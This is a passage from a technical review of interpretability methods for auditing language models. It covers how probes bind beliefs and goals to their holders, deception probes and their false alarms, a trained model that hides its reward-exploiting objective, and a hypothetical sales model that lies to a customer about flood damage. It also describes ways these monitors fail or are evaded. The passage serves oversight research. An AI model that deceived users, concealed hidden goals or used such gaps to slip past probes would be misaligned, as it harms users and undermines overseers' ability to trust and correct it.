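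The decoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reads one activation at a time. If a model keeps Alice and Bob at separate tokens and matches them by tags, a single vector may not contain enough information to show how they are matched, and even a fluent sentence about the pair would be partly a guess. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extends the method to several layers and positions, which should help. Its tests cover hidden knowledge, misleading hints and silent fabrication, and they showed that long training could make some of the results worse.

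The second half of a natural language autoencoder, which reconstructs an activation from its description, can be used as a simple test of binding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. One could instead swap the names in a description, so that "Alice distrusts Bob" becomes "Bob distrusts Alice", and reconstruct the activation from both versions. If both reconstructions match the real activation equally well, the order of the names in the description is not evidence of who distrusts whom.

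## Reading beliefs and goals: what must be bound to what

Suppose an audit concludes that a model wants to mislead the user. To support this, the auditor has to establish who has the attitude (the holder), what kind of attitude it is (wanting, believing, pretending), what it is about (its content), and who does what to whom within that content. Changing any one of these gives a different claim:

| Part changed | Resulting claim |
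|---|---|
| None | The model wants to mislead the user. |
| Holder | The company that deployed the model wants it to mislead the user. |
| Attitude | The model suspects that it is misleading the user. |
| Content | The model wants to correct the user. |
| Roles within the content | The model wants the user to mislead it, for example in an exercise on spotting scams. |

In the original claim, the model both has the goal and would do the misleading. A code that bound the model only to "agent" would not distinguish between these two roles.

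Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to recover whole attitudes, not just a list of active concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition could be the content of a goal, a belief or a supposition. Chalmers counts very simple states as goals, including a thermostat's target temperature, so an auditor can look for goals without first settling whether the model has a mind.

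Probes for truth have the same problem. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cautions against concluding that a model believes a sentence because a probe labels it "true". If a prompt begins "Suppose that whales are fish", the right label for "whales have gills" depends on whether the model treats the opening as a fact or as a supposition.

Chalmers also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which persist while inactive. A network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. Most experiments on binding in language models concern activations, since they study how a model binds facts from a short prompt while processing it. Auditors who worry about a model's goals are usually asking about goals that persist beyond a single prompt.

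### Right about the topic, wrong about the holder

A probe can go wrong even if the model has recorded the holder correctly. Suppose a vector has three entries. The first is 2 if the text involves deception, the second is 1 if the model is the deceiver, and the third is 1 if the user is. Each entry is otherwise 0. An auditor trains a probe on conversations in which the model deceives the user, (2, 1, 0), and on ordinary conversations, (0, 0, 0). The smallest weights that give the deceptive conversations a score of 1 and the ordinary ones a score of 0 are (0.4, 0.2, 0). With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the probe makes no mistakes on new conversations of these two kinds.

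Then a user admits to lying to an employer. The vector is (2, 0, 1), the score is 0.8, and the alarm goes off. The conversation involves deception, but by the user rather than the model. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a deceiving model and one in 100 mentions somebody else's lies, about 99% of the alarms will be false.

The auditor can retrain the probe with deceiving users among the negative examples. The smallest weights that work are then about (0.22, 0.56, −0.44), which give 1 for a deceiving model and 0 for a deceiving user. But representing a con artist in a short story would require a fourth entry, which had no effect on training. That story scores 0.44, just below the threshold. The auditor therefore has to test each kind of holder separately.

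### What deception probes respond to

Real probes make similar mistakes. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, tested deception probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) on texts that sounded deceptive but involved no intent to deceive. In some, the model was sarcastic or played a game of giving only wrong answers. In others, it spoke as a medieval peasant or an alien whose limited knowledge led to false statements. In a third group, it recited, translated or paraphrased somebody else's deceptive line. The probes often had high false alarm rates. In the terms used here, they failed to distinguish lying from joking, and the model from a character or a person it was quoting.

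*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that such probes detect intent rather than particular content. Each statement in its training examples, such as one about blue whales, appears both with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, so the statement's content can't be what the probe detects. But the deceptive person is a character the model is told to play, so the probe could be detecting the character's intent instead of the model's.

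A better way to control for the topic is to compare honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this, and reports that probes can catch deception that a model does not put into words. The researchers first asked models multiple-choice questions without any pressure and kept those that a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards another letter, and sampled up to 16 answers to each hinted prompt. This gave 197 to 601 questions per model with both an honest and a deceptive answer. Since the two answers share a prompt, its topic can't explain a difference between them, and the answers given without pressure show that the belief is the model's own. The probe could still be detecting agreement with the hint rather than conflict with the belief. Adding hints that point to the letter the model already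 believes is correct would help to distinguish these possibilities.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two versions of Mistral 7B. On text that the models had written themselves, a probe always detected the "liar" and never detected the "fanatic", which rationalises its behaviour. On text that the researchers had written, it always detected both. Both results are a problem for auditors. A model that has come to endorse a harmful goal may show no sign of deception, because it has nothing to hide. And since the probe's results differed so much on the models' own text but not on the researchers' text, in the second case it may be responding to the text rather than to the model.

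A probe for test awareness could fail in the same way. If its training examples contrast test questions with ordinary requests, the probe may activate when a teacher asks for help writing an exam.

### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to read whole facts instead of topics. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", their three-step method should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They used Tulu-2-13b and texts that each give the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, six facts in total.

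The first step finds the items by running a separate probe for each category (names, countries, occupations and foods) on every token. The country probe's direction for Peru, for example, is the average vector of tokens that represent Peru minus the average over all countries. The probe outputs the country whose direction has the largest inner product with the token's vector, or "none" if every inner product is below a threshold.

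The second step finds a binding subspace, the part of the vector that shows which items belong together. Take a text in which Alice lives in Laos and Bob in Peru. Feng and colleagues first erase the binding by moving the tags of the two people to their midpoint, and likewise the tags of the two countries. The model can then only guess who lives where, so it gives the right country a probability of about 0.5. Next, they add a small vector x to Alice and subtract it from Bob, and add y to Laos and subtract it from Peru. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer, then

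F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy,

where H is a matrix that shows which directions have to match. Changing only the people or only the countries leaves F at 0.5, so first derivatives reveal nothing. The second derivative, taken once with respect to x and once with respect to y, is H.

For instance, suppose the vectors have two entries and H is zero except for a 0.4 in the top left corner. Then F = 0.5 + 0.4x₁y₁. Moving both the people and the countries by 1 along the first dimension raises F to 0.9, and moving them in opposite directions lowers it to 0.1. The second dimension has no effect, so it isn't part of the binding subspace. In the real model, the researchers ranked the directions by their effect and kept the top 50 out of 5,120.

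In the third step, the method assembles the facts by matching each country, occupation and food to the name whose vector is most similar within the binding subspace.

Feng and colleagues checked the subspace by swapping its contents between two people, and the model's answers about them changed accordingly. The swaps also worked with a third person, even though the researchers had found the subspace using texts about only two. But with three people, the similarity scores didn't clearly separate the second from the third, and the researchers say the method may be too noisy for more than two. This is a serious limit for audits, where the possible holders of a belief or goal include the model, the user and whoever they are talking about.

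### When the answers are wrong but the bindings are right

The main tests compared the probes with asking the model directly, in ordinary conditions and when a prompt injection or a backdoor made it answer falsely. The injection put "Always answer the opposite." in front of the text. The researchers created the backdoor by fine-tuning the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The score is the number of facts in both the decoded set and the true set, divided by the number in either.

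| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates with prompt injection | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories with prompt injection | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations with prompt injection | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish translations with backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

A method that found every item but paired them at random would get about three of the six facts right. The two sets would then contain nine different facts between them, for a score of 3/9 (0.33). A random subspace also scored 0.33 on the templates. Even the lowest probe score, 0.68 with the backdoor, is well above that, so the model still bound most items correctly while it answered falsely. However, the probes recovered all six facts for only 55% of the short stories, 26% of the Spanish texts and 9% of the Spanish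 texts with the backdoor.

The test for gender bias used texts that link a job to a gender through a country. In one, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada. The text says the resident of Singapore is a man and the resident of Canada is a woman, so the CEO is a woman. Both the model's answers and the probes were more accurate when the facts matched the stereotype, but the difference was much smaller for the probes. Feng and colleagues infer that bias affects both how the model binds gender to occupation and how it later answers questions.

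Dai and colleagues ran the same test with their grid of entities and relations. They used the vector at a word such as "female" to predict which entity in the text the word belonged to. Accuracy was 0.95 for stereotypical texts and 0.94 for the others, higher than the averages Feng and colleagues reported. However, the main experiments with the grid used Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B instead of Tulu-2-13b, so the change of models may explain some of the improvement. The task is also easy, since each text has only two people.

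Propositional probes are more useful to an auditor than a list of concepts, but they leave out parts of the claim. The method infers the relation from the category, so it always interprets a country as where someone lives. It can't represent "Alice distrusts Bob", where both items are names. It also has no step for identifying who holds an attitude or what the attitude is. For "Carol thinks that Greg lives in Peru", it might well return LivesIn(Greg, Peru) as a plain fact.

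### Beliefs of characters and beliefs of the model

Some experiments do vary who holds the belief. In some of their stories about Bob's bottle and Carla's cup, Prakash and colleagues stated whether one character could see what the other did. If Carla can't see Bob, the right answer to "What does Carla believe Bob's bottle contains?" is "unknown". If she can, her belief should reflect his action.

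They found that the model links the two characters with another code, which they call a visibility ID. When asked about Carla's beliefs, the model uses this code to look up what Bob did and adds it to what Carla knows. This is another lookback, with the visibility ID as its reference.

A related experiment shows that the answer depends on who the holder is. The researchers asked about a character who didn't appear in the story, so the model answered "unknown". When they copied in vectors from a run whose story included that character, the answer changed, at some layers, to a drink from the story.

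These results show that large models can keep track of which character believes what, but not how a model would mark a belief as its own. In 2024 Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang trained probes to read both what a story's main character believes and what is true in the story, and treated the second as the model's own belief. This is reasonable only if the model treats the story as true. A chatbot also has no single name in its conversations. It may appear as "you" in its instructions, as "I" in its replies, or only as the marker that opens its turn, so finding the token to examine is harder than it is for Carla.

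### Whose knowledge a probe reads

A probe can predict whether a model's answers are correct without reading anything specific to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict correctness from the model's own representation of each question and from another model's representation of it. On standard evaluations, the model's own representations gave no advantage. They suspect this is because different models mostly get the same questions right. If so, the probe may be measuring how hard the question is.

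Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied a model whose activations seemed to contain information missing from its answers. In 1,200 prompts, they asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model always answered yes. A linear probe on its activations still scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one 96% of the time.

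Some of the invalid conclusions contained the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped. The probe ranked these correctly 90% of the time, so the activations must record more than which words are present. This is good evidence of binding, although there were only 73 such cases. A probe on another model, Phi-3.5, did better on the overall task, at 99%. Whether a conclusion follows is a fact about the text, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model has a belief about it.

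Most of the hidden information was also available without a probe. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time. This difference was usually higher for valid conclusions, but it was positive for invalid ones too, so the model always answered "yes". Moving the threshold for "yes" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8B version of the model, the probe's ranking was less than one percentage point better than the ranking from the output scores.

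Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations for an uninformative answer. If the output scores rank the options well, the threshold is wrong. If only a linear probe ranks them well, the model has computed a verdict that doesn't reach its answer, a case they call concealment. If neither does, there is nothing for a linear probe to find. "Concealment" here describes where the information is and doesn't imply that the model intends to hide anything.

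How successful a probe looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that using a direction in the activations to choose answers to factual multiple-choice questions was more accurate than using the model's own probabilities, by up to 32 percentage points. But when a model answered trivia questions in its own words, using the direction to pick one of five answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Villuri and colleagues found that, for free-form answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. They also found that rough automatic labels of correctness can make a probe look successful when it isn't.

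*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that attitudes that drive a model's replies should be easier to find than others. In that study, activations predicted whether an answer was correct at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt did. The model itself determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so its activations must encode this at some point. Correctness also depends on the outside world, so the model need not represent whether its answer is correct. By the same reasoning, an intention that drives a reply should leave a trace in the activations that produce it, but the trace may encode only what the model will do and not why.

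### A readable choice with unreadable labels

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) found that a model's choice can be easy to read even when its bindings are hard to read. The prompts described two routes, A and B, through a series of states with arbitrary labels, and Gemma-4-31B-it had to choose the route with the better reward. Just before the model answered, linear probes could read its choice with 97 to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe for the first state on the chosen route performed close to chance, even though the prompt named that state.

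The probe compared the model's vector with a vector for each label, and the label vectors were the problem. Sion had taken them from the model's input table, where a label has the same vector in every prompt. When he instead used the vectors at the labels' positions in the prompt, accuracy rose to about 96%. Address-based binding would explain this, because the vector before the answer might contain a pointer to a position in the prompt rather than the label itself.

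The new method created another problem for Sion's main question, which was whether the model represented the route it did not choose. At the second step there were only two states, one on each route, so identifying the chosen state was enough to infer the other. A control that inferred the unchosen state this way was right for both prompts in a pair 82% of the time, compared with 69% for the probe that looked for it directly. Similarly, if a conversation has only two parties, a probe that detects "the user is not the deceiver" looks just like one that detects "the model is the deceiver".

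Sion then wrote pairs of prompts in which the unchosen route continued through different states while the choice and the label vectors stayed the same. The probe was right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. On similar material, it identified the first state on the chosen route 89% of the time, so the method worked. Sion concludes only that this probe did not detect the unchosen route, which the model may still have represented.

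### Audits for hidden objectives

A goal stored in a model's weights may not show up in its activations in most conversations. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They asked four teams to find this goal, and three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

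The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, but finding features related to these biases would, on its own, reveal little about whether the model itself aimed to exploit them. The training documents described the biases at length, so a model that had only read about them would probably have such features too. The model's behaviour was better evidence of a goal, because it also exploited biases that it had read about but never practised exploiting.

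The audited model had learned to conceal its objective when it wrote the assistant's replies, but it sometimes revealed the objective when the researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation. An auditor who found the objective active during a user's turn would be wrong to attribute it to the user.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning has a similar strength and weakness. Narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated text, and adding that shift back in makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. This reveals the topic of the training, but training a model to give dangerous medical advice and training it to recognise such advice might produce similar shifts.

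*Telling FIBS* also includes tests on models with hidden goals. Checking a model's statements about itself helps here, because "I have no such goal" specifies whose goal is in question. If a reliable lie detector flags that sentence but not the model's truthful denials of other goals, this is better evidence about who holds the goal than an active feature for the goal's topic.

### A worked audit: "the model wants to mislead the user"

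Suppose a car dealer uses a model to answer customers. The model's instructions include an inspection report that records flood damage to car A and none to car B. A customer mentions that another dealer once lied to her about flood damage, then asks about car A. The model replies that car A has never been flooded, and a deception probe gives a high score. The model's goal may be to mislead her. Or it may have mixed up the two cars, and the probe may be responding to the other dealer's lie.

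The binding to test first is between the deceiver and the deception, because the alarm is irrelevant if it concerns the other dealer. The auditor writes a second version of the conversation in which the other dealer was honest, and samples replies until each version has a truthful and a false one. It's best to use replies that the model writes itself, since the "fanatic" gave such different results on prepared text. The average probe scores, with made-up numbers, might be:

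| | Truthful reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|
| The other dealer lied | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The other dealer was honest | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The other dealer's lie raises the score by 0.7 and the model's false reply raises it by only 0.1, so the alarm is no evidence against the model. If the false reply had caused most of the increase, the auditor would continue investigating.

The auditor next checks whether the model has bound the flood damage to car A. Before training any probe, the auditor asks which car was flooded, in a separate run without the customer, and compares the output scores for A and B. If B scores higher, the model has probably mixed up the cars, and its reply was an honest mistake. If A scores higher, the model has the right information. Auditors who need to read this binding from the last token should ask about it first, because Tang and colleagues found that the last token held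 only the contents of the box being asked about.

The most direct test of the claim is to change who the deceiver is while keeping deception as the topic. The auditor estimates this change from pairs of texts that use the same words but swap the deceiver and the deceived. The auditor then subtracts "the model as deceiver" and adds "the other dealer as deceiver" at every token from the customer's question onwards. If an intention to mislead the customer drives the reply, the model should now tell her about the flood damage. Removing the topic of deception would be a weaker test, because it could also change a reply influenced by the customer's story about the other dealer.

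The edit needs two controls. An edit of the same size that replaces the other dealer with a third person should not affect the reply. In a model explicitly instructed to mislead customers, the original edit should make the reply truthful.

If the edit fails even in the model with explicit instructions, the auditor has learned only that the edit doesn't work. If it succeeds there but not in the original conversation, the reply probably doesn't depend on that record at those tokens. Several explanations would remain:

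- The model may represent deception differently when nobody has told it to deceive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares the two cases and reports that detecting deception and controlling it can come apart.
- It may have recovered the original information from tokens that the auditor did not edit.
- Training may have taught it to tell every customer that a car is undamaged, without any record of a deceiver.
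- It may have had no intention to mislead her.

The auditor can't conclude from a failed edit that the last of these is true.

If the edit makes the reply truthful, the auditor has good evidence that the model intended to mislead this customer in this conversation. But the intention might come from the prompt, for example an instruction to sell car A by the end of the day. To show that the goal is in the weights, the auditor would have to remove such instructions and find the same dependence with other products and customers. If the auditor suspects that a particular round of fine-tuning caused the goal, the dependence should also be absent from the model before that round.
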